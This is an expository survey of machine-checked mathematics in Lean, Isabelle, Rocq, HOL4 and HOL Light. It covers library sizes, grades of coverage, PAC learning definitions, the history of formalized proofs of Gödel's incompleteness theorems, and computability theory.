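# How far proof assistant libraries cover learning theory, computability and provability logic

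## What proof assistants and their libraries contain

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which a user writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The program checks every step of a proof and reports any errors, but it does not have to find the proof, which is supplied by a person or, these days, often an AI system. Most of the machine-checked work on learning theory, computability and provability logic is in five systems: Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL4 and HOL Light.

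Proof assistants are based on different logics. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL (the form of Isabelle most users work in) use simple type theory, according to *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems for AI provers. Rocq and Lean use dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value, so "lists of length n" is a separate type for each n. In practice, a proof written for one system can't be used directly in another, so someone has to rewrite it.

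### A theorem in Lean, line by line

Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, introduce Lean with the fact that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. A file that proves it from scratch fits in ten lines:

```lean
inductive N where
  | zero : N
  | succ : N → N

def plus : N → N → N
  | m, .zero   => m
  | m, .succ n => .succ (plus m n)

theorem zero_plus (n : N) : plus .zero n = n := by
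  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [plus, ih]
```

The first three lines define the natural numbers. A value of type `N` is either `zero` or the successor, `succ`, of another value of type `N`, so 2 is `succ (succ zero)`. The next three lines define addition by recursion on the second argument: m plus zero is m, and m plus the successor of n is the successor of m plus n. The line that starts with `theorem` names the theorem and states that zero plus n equals n for any n of type `N`. The proof needs induction because the definition only covers adding zero on the right.

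The word `by` introduces tactics, instructions that turn the current goal into simpler goals until none remains. `induction n` splits the goal in two. In the `zero` case, Lean computes both sides to zero, and `rfl`, for reflexivity, closes the goal. In the `succ k` case, the proof can use the hypothesis `ih`, that zero plus k equals k. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal first with the definition of `plus`, which yields `succ (plus zero k) = succ k`, and then with `ih`, which makes the two sides identical.

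Tactics are a convenience for producing an expression, often a long one. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that expression. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof is essentially type checking, as Yang and colleagues explain. As long as the kernel is sound, a bug in a tactic or a bad guess by a language model wastes time but does not make Lean accept a false theorem.

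### What the check guarantees

An accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions mean what the reader thinks they mean. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to formalize 3/2 = 1.5 but forgets to specify the type of number. Lean then takes 3 and 2 to be natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the result is the statement 3/2 = 1, which is provable but not what was intended.

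Subtraction can mislead in the same way, since 2 − 5 is 0 on Lean's natural numbers. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of an automatic check that warns about this. A third convention directly affects learning theory. In Mathlib, the central library of Lean 4, the integral of a function that is not integrable is 0 (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Because an expected loss is an integral, a predictor can have an expected loss of zero in a carelessly stated theorem when the true value is infinite.

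A reader who wants to rely on a machine-checked theorem can skip the proof but has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is often not much reading. Yanahama and Sannai counted 1,963 declarations beneath the main theorem of a Lean project on Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series. After they removed everything that matters only to proofs, 5 remained, including the theorem itself. They took the definitions in Mathlib on trust. In a project on digital signatures, which consists largely of definitions, the same method removed only 27% on average.

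Lean also lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. It prints a warning but treats the statement as proved, so a whole project can compile even though its main lemma has no proof. A development with no such placeholders is called "sorry-free". A sorry-free project may still assume several statements without proof, because a user can declare them as axioms, and Lean gives no warning when later proofs use them.

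The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom its proof depends on, including any hidden `sorry`. Rothgang advises reviewers of a formalization to accept at most three standard axioms: propositional extensionality, which makes two statements equal when each implies the other; choice, which picks an element from any type that has one; and the axiom for quotients, which makes equivalent elements represent the same class. He intends this test for proofs written in good faith. For a fully robust check, he recommends a separate tool, comparator, which compares the submitted proof with a statement the reviewer has put in their own file.

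### The libraries and their sizes

A proof assistant's library holds definitions and proved theorems that later proofs can use, so that nobody has to define the natural numbers again for each theorem. How hard a result is to formalize depends a good deal on whether the library already has what the proof needs.

Mathlib dates from 2017. Rothgang, of the University of Bonn, reported that it had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors in August 2026. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) gives the same numbers of theorems and definitions for September. Yang and colleagues reported 161,483 theorems in late 2024, so the number grew by about three quarters in under two years. These totals may overstate how much people have written, because Lean generates many theorems automatically, such as the additive version of a theorem about multiplication,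 and Mathlib's statistics page appears to count them. When Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, tried to count only what people had written, he got different numbers, and the discussion that followed among Mathlib's developers did not settle what should count as a theorem. Lines of code are a cruder measure but easier to compare. Baanen and colleagues reported 1.9 million for Mathlib in August 2025.

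Isabelle's library is split between the distribution that users download and the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP). The distribution (the January 2026 release is Isabelle2025-2) holds about 900,000 lines, mostly general material such as analysis and algebra. The AFP, which Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004, holds more specialized work. In a 2025 talk, *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, AFP editor Eberl reported 929 articles by 566 authors, with 300,000 lemmas in 5.3 million lines. The AFP was then two to three times the size of Mathlib, though Baanen and colleagues note that about half of its articles deal with particular algorithms.

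Rocq has no single library of this kind. Its Mathematical Components library, at 150,000 lines, is far smaller than Mathlib, yet people have used Rocq to formalize the four colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in group theory with a famously long proof. All Rocq packages together are much larger than the AFP, according to Eberl, but nobody maintains them as one collection, they duplicate one another, and many do not work together.

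HOL4, like Rocq, is on Huch's list of systems whose libraries exceed a million non-empty lines. HOL Light is not, but it does well on a popular benchmark, Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems. Eberl counted 89 of them proved in HOL Light, against 92 in Isabelle, 82 in Lean and 79 in Rocq. A theorem proved in a system may not be in its library, though. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), which tests ways to measure how interesting a theorem is, matched 81 theorems to HOL Light's page for Wiedijk's list and found only 27 of them in the library proper.

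### Four grades of coverage

The same distinction matters for every result in learning theory and logic. It gives four grades, defined from the standpoint of someone who works in Lean.

- In a central library: Mathlib contains the result.
- In a stand-alone package: a Lean project that builds on Mathlib, with its own maintainers and a pinned version of Mathlib, contains it.
- In another system only: Isabelle, Rocq, HOL4 or HOL Light has it and no known Lean project does. A proof in the AFP belongs here, however well the editors look after it.
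- Not found: searches turned up no machine-checked proof, which does not exclude one that nobody has announced.

One reason the grade matters is that it affects how a formalization is reviewed. Anyone may comment on a proposed addition to Mathlib, a group of 60 reviewers can recommend it, and the 28 maintainers among them decide. They look at definitions as well as proofs, and the kernel cannot check whether a definition captures the intended concept. The Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) has a lighter procedure. Its *About* page describes a collection organized like a scientific journal, with refereed submissions, but Eberl says that an editor nearly always does the review alone, that requirements are generally low, and that editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that an entry formalizes what its authors claim. A stand-alone package has whatever review its authors arrange, which may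 be none.

The grades differ even more in upkeep. Mathlib's contributors rename, generalize and reorganize all the time, and Baanen and colleagues warn that code written for one version may fail to compile with a newer one. A renamed theorem keeps its old name for several months, with a warning attached. Within Mathlib, whoever makes a change also has to deal with its effects on the rest of the library. Similarly, a person who breaks an AFP entry repairs it, usually within a week or two. The maintainers of a stand-alone package have to do this work themselves, and when they stop, the package stays stuck at the last version of Mathlib it worked with. Eberl reports that Isabelle developments outside the AFP soon succumb to "bit rot" unless a company or a big research group supports them, and he gives Jeremy Avigad's formalization of the prime number theorem as an example.

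Results also differ in whether a later proof can import them. All of Mathlib loads together, but two stand-alone packages may depend on different versions of it, and then no file can import both until somebody updates one of them. Even with matching versions, each package may have its own definition of, say, a learnable class, and a theorem about one definition does not carry over to the other until someone proves that they agree. A maintained collection does not by itself solve these problems, since most AFP entries are not used by any other entry.

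Lean users have begun to build options between Mathlib and stand-alone projects. Rothgang lists LeanPool, which gathers significant outside projects in one repository and allows conflicting definitions; Palomar, an index of formalizations with audited main statements; and Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib. Results in these places still count as stand-alone. That grade doesn't measure quality, since good work can stay outside Mathlib because no maintainer has the expertise or time to review it. Rothgang also describes how far Mathlib's scope should extend as controversial, and his test cases include Mathlib's own computability folder and CSLib, a separate Lean library for computer science.

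### Risk and PAC learnability

Learning theory studies how well a prediction rule chosen from data will do on new data. In spam filtering, for example, the set $X$ of inputs consists of emails, and each email is labelled 0 if it is wanted or 1 if it is spam. A hypothesis is a function $h : X \to \{0,1\}$, and a learning algorithm chooses one from a set $H$ of such functions, called the hypothesis class. Emails and their labels come from an unknown probability distribution $D$. The algorithm receives only a sample $S$ of $m$ labelled examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, drawn independently from $D$.

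The true risk of $h$ is its probability of error on a fresh example, and the empirical risk is its share of errors on the sample:

$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y], \qquad L_S(h) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : h(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

The algorithm can compute the second, but the user cares about the first. Most theorems of the field bound the gap between them.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", an idea that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class $H$ is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm $A$ and a function $m_H(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that, for all $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, for every distribution $D$ under which some hypothesis in $H$ has true risk zero, and for every sample size $m \geq m_H(\varepsilon,\delta)$,

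$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\left[L_D(A(S)) \leq \varepsilon\right] \geq 1-\delta.$$

Here the user tolerates an error of up to $\varepsilon$ ("approximately") and a chance of up to $\delta$ that an unrepresentative sample makes the algorithm exceed that error ("probably"). The agnostic version drops the assumption of a perfect hypothesis and requires only that $L_D(A(S))$ be at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest risk attainable in $H$.

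Every finite hypothesis class $H$ is PAC learnable. Let $A$ return any hypothesis that makes no error on the sample. A hypothesis with true risk above $\varepsilon$ makes no error on $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them makes no error on the sample is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ once $m \geq \ln(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon$. With 1,000 hypotheses, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 231 examples suffice.

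A formal definition must order the quantifiers so that the sample size depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on $D$. If the sample size could also depend on $D$, the definition would describe a weaker property, and the kernel would still accept theorems about it. The set of samples on which $A$ fails must also be measurable so that it has a probability, a requirement textbooks often pass over.

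Learning theory for infinite classes needs more advanced mathematics, and the theory of what machines can compute and prove draws on other areas. Measure-theoretic probability includes limit theorems such as the law of large numbers, by which averages of independent observations converge to the expected value. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that an average is far from its expected value, and Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds use such inequalities to bound true risk. By the fundamental theorem of PAC learning, a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Information theory relates entropy, the uncertainty in a random source, to divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. Computability theory shows that no program can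 decide for every program whether it halts, and complexity theory classifies solvable problems by the time and memory they take. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff induction and AIXI are an idealized predictor and an idealized agent that favour short programs, and there are theorems about both. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some sentence neither provable nor refutable, and cannot prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P, and provability logic describes the general laws of such reasoning.

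## Gödel's incompleteness theorems, 1986 to 2023

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are about formal theories that contain some arithmetic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the successor function $S$ (add one), addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for every formula. The notation $T \vdash \varphi$ means that the theory $T$ proves the sentence $\varphi$, and $\bot$ is a contradiction such as $0 = S0$.

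- First incompleteness theorem: if $T$ is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognize, then for some sentence $\varphi$, $T$ proves neither $\varphi$ nor $\neg\varphi$.
- Second incompleteness theorem: under similar conditions, $T$ does not prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, the sentence of arithmetic that expresses the consistency of $T$.

Gödel's version of the first theorem assumed more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. The second theorem needs more arithmetic than the first. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) prove the first for theories that need not have any induction, and the second for theories with induction for at least a simple class of formulas. Their stand-alone Lean package has contained both theorems since September 2024.

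### Coding formulas and proofs as numbers

The variables of PA stand for numbers, so a sentence of PA can only refer to formulas and proofs through numbers that code them. To arithmetize a theory is to set up such a code and to define notions like "formula" and "proof" in arithmetic. O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, used the Cantor pairing function, which gives every pair of numbers a different code:

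$$\langle a,b\rangle = a + (1 + 2 + \dots + (a+b)).$$

He gave each kind of expression a number and paired it with the codes of its parts. A small scheme of this type could use 0 for zero, 1 for successor, 2 for equality, 3 for negation and 4 for variables. The formula $\neg(S0 = 0)$, "one is not zero", then gets its code in four steps:

- $0$ has the code $\langle 0,0\rangle = 0$.
- $S0$ has the code $\langle 1,0\rangle = 1 + 1 = 2$.
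- $S0 = 0$ has the code $\langle 2,\langle 2,0\rangle\rangle = \langle 2,5\rangle = 2 + 28 = 30$.
- $\neg(S0 = 0)$ has the code $\langle 3,30\rangle = 3 + 561 = 564$.

Decoding 564 back into a formula starts with the largest sum $1 + 2 + \dots + k$ that does not exceed it, which is 561, with $k = 33$. The first component is therefore $564 - 561 = 3$, and the second is $33 - 3 = 30$. The 3 means negation, and 30 is decoded in the same way.

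Operations on formulas become functions on numbers. The variable $x_0$ has the code $\langle 4,0\rangle = 14$, and the formula $x_0 = 0$ has the code $\langle 2,\langle 14,0\rangle\rangle = 7383$. Substituting $S0$ for $x_0$ in this formula gives $S0 = 0$, which has the code 30. The substitution function on codes must therefore map $(7383, 0, 2)$ to 30, where 0 is the index of the variable and 2 is the code of $S0$.

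A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. Such a list also has a code, and a program can check whether $x$ codes a proof of the formula with code $y$. If $\mathrm{Prf}(x,y)$ expresses this relation, the provability predicate $\mathrm{Pr}(y)$ is the formula $\exists x\,\mathrm{Prf}(x,y)$.

The next step is to write $\mathrm{Prf}$ in the language of arithmetic, which has addition and multiplication but no recursion. A recursive computation is a list of steps, so a formula can describe it by stating that a suitable list exists, provided that numbers can code lists. Gödel's β-function codes a list as a pair $(x,y)$, where entry $i$, counting from 0, is the remainder of $x$ on division by $1 + (i+1)y$. The pair $(7,2)$ codes the list 1, 2, because 7 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 and remainder 2 on division by 5. The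 Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a pair for every finite list.

Finally, $T$ must prove enough facts about these formulas. A $\Sigma_1$ sentence states that there are numbers with a property that a finite computation can check, and $\mathrm{Pr}$ applied to a particular code is such a sentence. Even a weak theory proves every true $\Sigma_1$ sentence, because the computation that checks the numbers can be turned step by step into a proof in the theory. Paulson (2021) used this fact eight times in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (first published in 2015) to avoid writing gigantic formal derivations.

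### Diagonalization and the first theorem

Write $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ for the numeral of the code of $\varphi$, that is, for $SS\dots S0$ with the right number of $S$'s. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula $\alpha(x)$ there is a sentence $\delta$ with

$$T \vdash \delta \leftrightarrow \alpha(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner).$$

To construct $\delta$, let $d(n)$ be the code of the sentence that results when the numeral for $n$ replaces $x$ in the formula with code $n$. Let $\theta(x)$ be the formula $\alpha(d(x))$, let $m$ be its code, and let $\delta$ be $\theta(m)$. By the definition of $d$, $d(m)$ is the code of $\delta$. $T$ proves this by computation, so it also proves that $\delta$ and $\alpha(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner)$ are equivalent.

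Since arithmetic has no symbol for $d$, a formula must define it as a relation, and $T$ must prove that the relation yields only one value. This statement is not a $\Sigma_1$ sentence, so $\Sigma_1$-completeness does not apply to it. Paulson (2014), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for the Theory of Hereditarily Finite Sets*, reports about 600 lines of explicit reasoning for this proof.

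The proof of the first theorem uses $\neg\mathrm{Pr}(x)$ as $\alpha(x)$, so that $T \vdash \delta \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner)$. If $T$ proved $\delta$, some number would code the proof, so $\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner)$ would be a true $\Sigma_1$ sentence and $T$ would prove both it and its negation. A consistent $T$ therefore does not prove $\delta$. If $T$ proved $\neg\delta$, it would prove the false $\Sigma_1$ sentence $\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner)$, so $T$ does not prove $\neg\delta$ if all its provable $\Sigma_1$ sentences are true. Rosser extended the result to all consistent theories by using a different sentence, equivalent to "for every proof of this sentence there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code".

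### The derivability conditions and the second theorem

The usual proof of the second theorem uses three properties of the provability predicate, the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions. For all sentences $\varphi$ and $\psi$:

- D1: if $T \vdash \varphi$, then $T \vdash \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$.
- D2: $T \vdash \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\to\psi\urcorner) \to (\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \to \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\psi\urcorner))$.
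- D3: $T \vdash \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \to \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)\urcorner)$.

These conditions allow a short proof. Let $\delta$ be the sentence from the first theorem, and argue inside $T$. Suppose that $\delta$ is provable. By D3, it is provable that $\delta$ is provable. From $T \vdash \delta \to \neg\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner)$, D1 and D2, it is also provable that $\delta$ is not provable. By D2, $\bot$ is then provable. $T$ therefore proves $\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner) \to \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\bot\urcorner)$. Since $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ is $\neg\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\bot\urcorner)$, $T$ proves $\mathrm{Con}(T) \to \neg\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner)$ and hence $\mathrm{Con}(T) \to \delta$. If $T$ proved $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, it would prove $\delta$, which the first theorem excludes.

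Most of the work goes into D3. D1 is a fact about $T$ that a user can prove in Isabelle or Lean with all the tools of the proof assistant: given a proof of $\varphi$, take its code and let $T$ check it. For D3, $T$ itself has to prove the implication, and it has no particular proof of $\varphi$ to compute with. The standard route is to show that $T$ proves its own completeness for $\Sigma_1$ sentences, which means that for every $\Sigma_1$ sentence $\sigma$,

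$$T \vdash \sigma \to \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\sigma\urcorner).$$

D3 is the case where $\sigma$ is $\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$. The proof is by induction on the structure of $\sigma$, and it has to cover formulas with free variables because the parts of $\sigma$ contain them. At each stage the user has to work in the calculus of $T$ to derive facts about coded formulas, substitutions and proofs. Saitou and Noguchi describe this as work in a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system. Paulson points out that the calculus has no simplifier and no recursion, and proving the elementary properties of the subset relation alone took him over 200 lines of proof script.

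A provability predicate can correctly pick out the provable sentences and still not satisfy the second theorem. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, recall examples of predicates for which $T \vdash \varphi$ holds exactly when $T \vdash \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ does, but the second theorem fails. A similar predicate, based on Rosser's idea, is "$y$ has a proof, and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation". If $T$ is consistent, this predicate is true of exactly the sentences $T$ proves. But whenever $T$ refutes a sentence, it proves that the sentence is not provable in Rosser's sense. Since $T$ refutes $\bot$, it proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense, which Saitou and Noguchi have checked in Lean. Anyone who wants to rely on a machine-checked second theorem therefore has to read its definition of $\mathrm{Pr}$. According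 to Paulson, the necessary definitions amount to a computer program many pages long.

### The machine-checked proofs

Six developments from this period prove one or both theorems, none of them in Lean. Based on these alone, the theorems would be graded "in another system only", but the Lean package raises the grade to "in a stand-alone package".

| Development | System | Theory | Theorems | Main conditions or assumptions |
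|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar, 1986 | Nqthm | hereditarily finite sets (Z2) | first | only finitely many additional axioms |
| O'Connor, 2005 | Rocq (then Coq) | weak arithmetic (NN); PA | first | set of axioms decidable and representable in the theory |
| Harrison, about 2005 | HOL Light | arithmetic | first | theory proves all true $\Sigma_1$ sentences |
| Paulson, 2013 | Isabelle | hereditarily finite sets (HF) | both | one additional axiom allowed, which must be true |
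| Popescu and Traytel, 2019 | Isabelle | unspecified | both | user proves the derivability conditions and other properties |
| Kirst and co-authors, by 2023 | Rocq | Robinson arithmetic and others | first | a form of Church's thesis for the Robinson arithmetic result |

Natarajan Shankar formalized the first incompleteness theorem for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, calls it the first deep, substantial proof formalized by machine. Shankar used Nqthm, the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, whose logic is based on a fragment of Lisp. An Nqthm user states a series of lemmas and the program searches for the proofs, so the user's main skill is choosing the lemmas. Shankar's book *Metamathematics, Machines, and Goedel's Proof* (1994) presents the result along with other theorems he checked in the same system.

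Shankar's base theory describes hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite, such as $\emptyset$ and $\{\emptyset,\{\emptyset\}\}$. Lists and pairs are easy to build from such sets, so he did not need the β-function. O'Connor points out that the result covers only finite extensions of the base theory. He also points out that it lets axioms introduce new symbols on the grounds that these axioms prove nothing new about the old symbols, but no machine had checked that claim.

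O'Connor worked in the language of arithmetic. His base theory NN has no induction and nine axioms: six for successor, addition and multiplication, and three for "less than". He proved that NN is essentially incomplete, meaning that every consistent extension in the same language is incomplete as long as its set of axioms is decidable and representable in the extension. The extension may have infinitely many axioms, as PA does. O'Connor used Rocq to prove that PA is consistent, then derived its incompleteness. The development has 7,036 lines of specifications and 37,906 lines of proof, not counting libraries.

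Substitution caused much of the difficulty. Replacing $x_0$ with $x_1$ in $\exists x_1\,\neg(x_1 = x_0)$ would produce the false formula $\exists x_1\,\neg(x_1 = x_1)$ unless the bound variable is renamed first. This renaming can give the formula a larger code, which breaks a recursion that relies on shrinking codes. O'Connor solved the problem with a function that calculates an upper bound for the code of the entire computation, searches for that code below the bound and reads off the result. Paulson notes that three substitution lemmas in O'Connor's development required a joint induction of 1,900 lines.

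Saitou and Noguchi write that O'Connor's implementation assumes as axioms several facts needed for the second theorem. This does not match the proof O'Connor described in 2005. He claimed only the first theorem, and said that proving the second would require D1 to D3, of which D3 would be the most difficult. The only axiom he mentions comes from a library, and his proof never uses it. Saitou and Noguchi also cite his 2009 thesis, and may be referring to that or to later code. Either way, their remark does not affect the first theorem. They are right that nobody before them had reported proving both theorems entirely within arithmetic, but O'Connor had done so for the first theorem.

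John Harrison's proof in HOL Light dates from about the same time. Before its release, O'Connor described it as a proof for every theory that proves all true $\Sigma_1$ sentences. Harrison had not yet shown that any particular theory does this, so the proof still lacked the representability work that takes up much of O'Connor's development.

Lawrence Paulson's development, in the AFP since 2013, contains the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. A logician had suggested to him that nobody had ever proved the theorem rigorously, and Paulson sympathized with that view after finishing the project. He followed a detailed account by Stanisław Świerczkowski based on the theory HF, whose axioms describe the empty set, adding one element to a set, and induction over sets built this way. Formulas are coded as nested tuples. The symbol $\in$ has the code $\langle 0,0\rangle$, and $t \in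 u$ has the code $\langle\langle 0,0\rangle, \ulcorner t\urcorner, \ulcorner u\urcorner\rangle$. Reasoning about codes in PA would require proving part of number theory inside the calculus, whereas in HF it relies on elementary facts about ordered pairs. The second theorem also needs a few laws of addition in HF, but no multiplication.

Paulson's proofs of both theorems together take fewer than 12,400 lines, a little over a quarter of the length of O'Connor's proof of the first theorem alone. They are shorter partly because he chose HF and partly because he used Isabelle's nominal package, which treats formulas that differ only in the names of bound variables as equal, so he rarely had to rename anything. To code formulas, he used Nicolaas de Bruijn's method, which replaces the name of each bound variable with the number of quantifiers between the variable and the quantifier that binds it.

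The formalization also exposed errors in the literature. Two were small: Świerczkowski misstated an axiom scheme and omitted a condition on free variables. The more serious errors were in the proof of D3. The induction needs, for each value of a variable $x$, the code $Q(x)$ of a term that denotes that value. HF has no symbol for $Q$, so both Świerczkowski and George Boolos, in his textbook on provability logic, replace it with a relation in a way that leaves $x$ free in the coded formula. Paulson found that this does not work, because the value of $x$ may itself be the code of a variable, and a later substitution would then change it. He corrected the proof by introducing a new variable $x'$ and assuming that $x'$ is a code for the value of $x$.

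Another gap is specific to sets. A set with two elements can be built by adding them in either order, so $Q(x)$ is not unique, whereas the number 3 can be written with $S$ and 0 in only one way. Świerczkowski chose one code using a total ordering of all hereditarily finite sets, which looked hard to define inside HF. Paulson avoided the ordering by proving the required facts about $\in$ and $\subseteq$ in a single induction that holds for any of the possible codes, in under 450 lines.

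Paulson's theorems apply to HF and to its extensions by a single true axiom. HF and PA are equivalent in strength, since each can interpret the other, but someone would have to formalize the translation before using his result to get the second incompleteness theorem for PA.

Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel developed an Isabelle framework that, instead of fixing a particular theory, leaves the formulas and the coding unspecified and states what the proofs require of them. Its file on the second theorem, *Theory Abstract_Second_Goedel*, assumes all three derivability conditions, so anyone who applies the theorem still has to prove D3 for their theory. The file's first lemma is the implication from $\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\delta\urcorner)$ to $\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\bot\urcorner)$. Popescu and Traytel applied the theorem to HF, using much of Paulson's code, and could then replace his condition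 that the additional axioms are true with the weaker condition that the theory is consistent.

Dominik Kirst and his co-authors avoided most of the coding by deriving the first theorem from computability. Suppose that $T$ is consistent and complete and that a program can list its theorems. To decide whether $T$ proves $\varphi$, one can search the list until $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$ appears, which must happen because $T$ is complete. If $T$ has enough arithmetic to prove that a program halts exactly when the program really halts, this search solves the halting problem, which no program can do. Kirst and Benjamin Peters used Stephen Kleene's refinement, which needs only consistency, to prove the essential incompleteness of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without the induction axioms of PA. They used Rocq's own functions instead of a concrete model of computation, since every function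 definable in Rocq without additional axioms is computable. They also assumed a form of Church's thesis, which states that a formal model of computation can compute all of these functions.

This route makes the first theorem much easier to prove but helps little with the second, which needs a provability predicate that satisfies D3. In a thesis on the same Rocq libraries, Bailitis used Church's thesis to prove the diagonal lemma and the first theorem. For the second, he had to define a provability predicate by hand, and he added function symbols to PA to make this easier. He formalized a large part of the proof that the predicate is correct but left D3 for future work.

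## Computability and complexity theory, up to 2026

Proof assistants cover computability theory much better than complexity theory. Since 2018, Mathlib has contained a proof that no program can decide the halting problem, but searches up to late 2026 found no definition of the complexity classes P and NP in it.

### Two ways to formalize computability

In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel each proposed a definition of computation, as Duve and Roth recount in *Foundations of Algorithmic Randomness and Computability*. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. In the lambda calculus, a program is an expression for a function, and running it means simplifying the expression by substitution. The partial recursive functions are functions on the natural numbers, built from zero, successor and projections by composition, recursion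 and unbounded search. The search $\mu n\,[f(a,n)=0]$ returns the least $n$ with $f(a,n)=0$ and runs forever if there is none. All three definitions give the same computable functions.

The usual way to formalize the theory is to define one of these models in the proof assistant. For each function claimed to be computable, the user must then prove that some program in the model computes it.

The halting problem shows what this involves. Let $\varphi_c$ be the partial function that program number $c$ computes, and suppose that some computable function $h$ solves the problem for programs that run on their own number: $h(c)=1$ if $\varphi_c(c)$ halts, and $h(c)=0$ if it does not. Define

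$$g(c) = \mu n\,[h(c)=0].$$

The search stops at $n=0$ if $h(c)=0$ and never ends if $h(c)=1$, so $g(c)$ halts exactly when $\varphi_c(c)$ does not. Since $g$ comes from $h$ by unbounded search, it is partial recursive and has a program number $e$. Then $\varphi_e(e)$, which is $g(e)$, halts exactly when it does not halt, so $h$ cannot exist.

Only the step that gives $g$ a program number depends on the model of computation. It takes one line here, but such steps add considerable overhead in longer arguments, according to *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq* (Forster, Kunze and Lauermann, 2022).

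Synthetic computability removes these steps. As in Kirst and Peters's proof of Gödel's first theorem, functions definable in Rocq take the place of programs. This works because Rocq's logic is constructive, so without extra axioms a user can only define a function by giving a way to compute it. Forster and colleagues don't define a model but assume a universal function, a single $\varphi$ such that every partial function on the numbers is $\varphi_e$ for some $e$. For the halting problem, suppose a Rocq function $d$ returns true on input $c$ exactly when $\varphi_c(c)$ halts. Let $g(c)$ return 0 if $d(c)$ is false and run forever if $d(c)$ is true. By the assumption, $g$ is $\varphi_e$ for some $e$, with no separate proof that $g$ is computable, and the contradiction follows as before.

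Lean's standard axioms contradict the assumption that every function is computable, because the axiom of choice lets a user define $h$ by cases even though no program computes it. In Lean, computability therefore has to be a property that a user proves about a function, relative to some model of computation.

### Computability from HOL4 to Rocq

Michael Norrish's computability theory in HOL4 (2011) uses the lambda calculus. Carneiro (2018), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, considers this cleaner than using Turing machines but notes that functions undefined on some inputs still cause complications.

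In Isabelle, Xu and colleagues (2013) used single-tape Turing machines with a fixed binary alphabet. According to *Theory Basics*, part of a later AFP entry by Frank Balbach, they constructed a universal machine, which simulates any other machine from its description. Asperti and Ricciotti also constructed one in Matita, a smaller proof assistant. Carneiro describes the process as long and arduous because of the encoding details. In January 2026, a Lean user reported having translated about 40% of the Isabelle universal machine into Lean.

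Carneiro formalized computability theory in Lean using partial recursive functions. Each function takes a single number, so a function of two arguments takes a code for the pair. The code of $(a,b)$ is $b^2+a$ if $a<b$ and $a^2+a+b$ otherwise, so $(2,3)$ has the code 11. This reduces the rule for composing functions of many arguments to ordinary composition.

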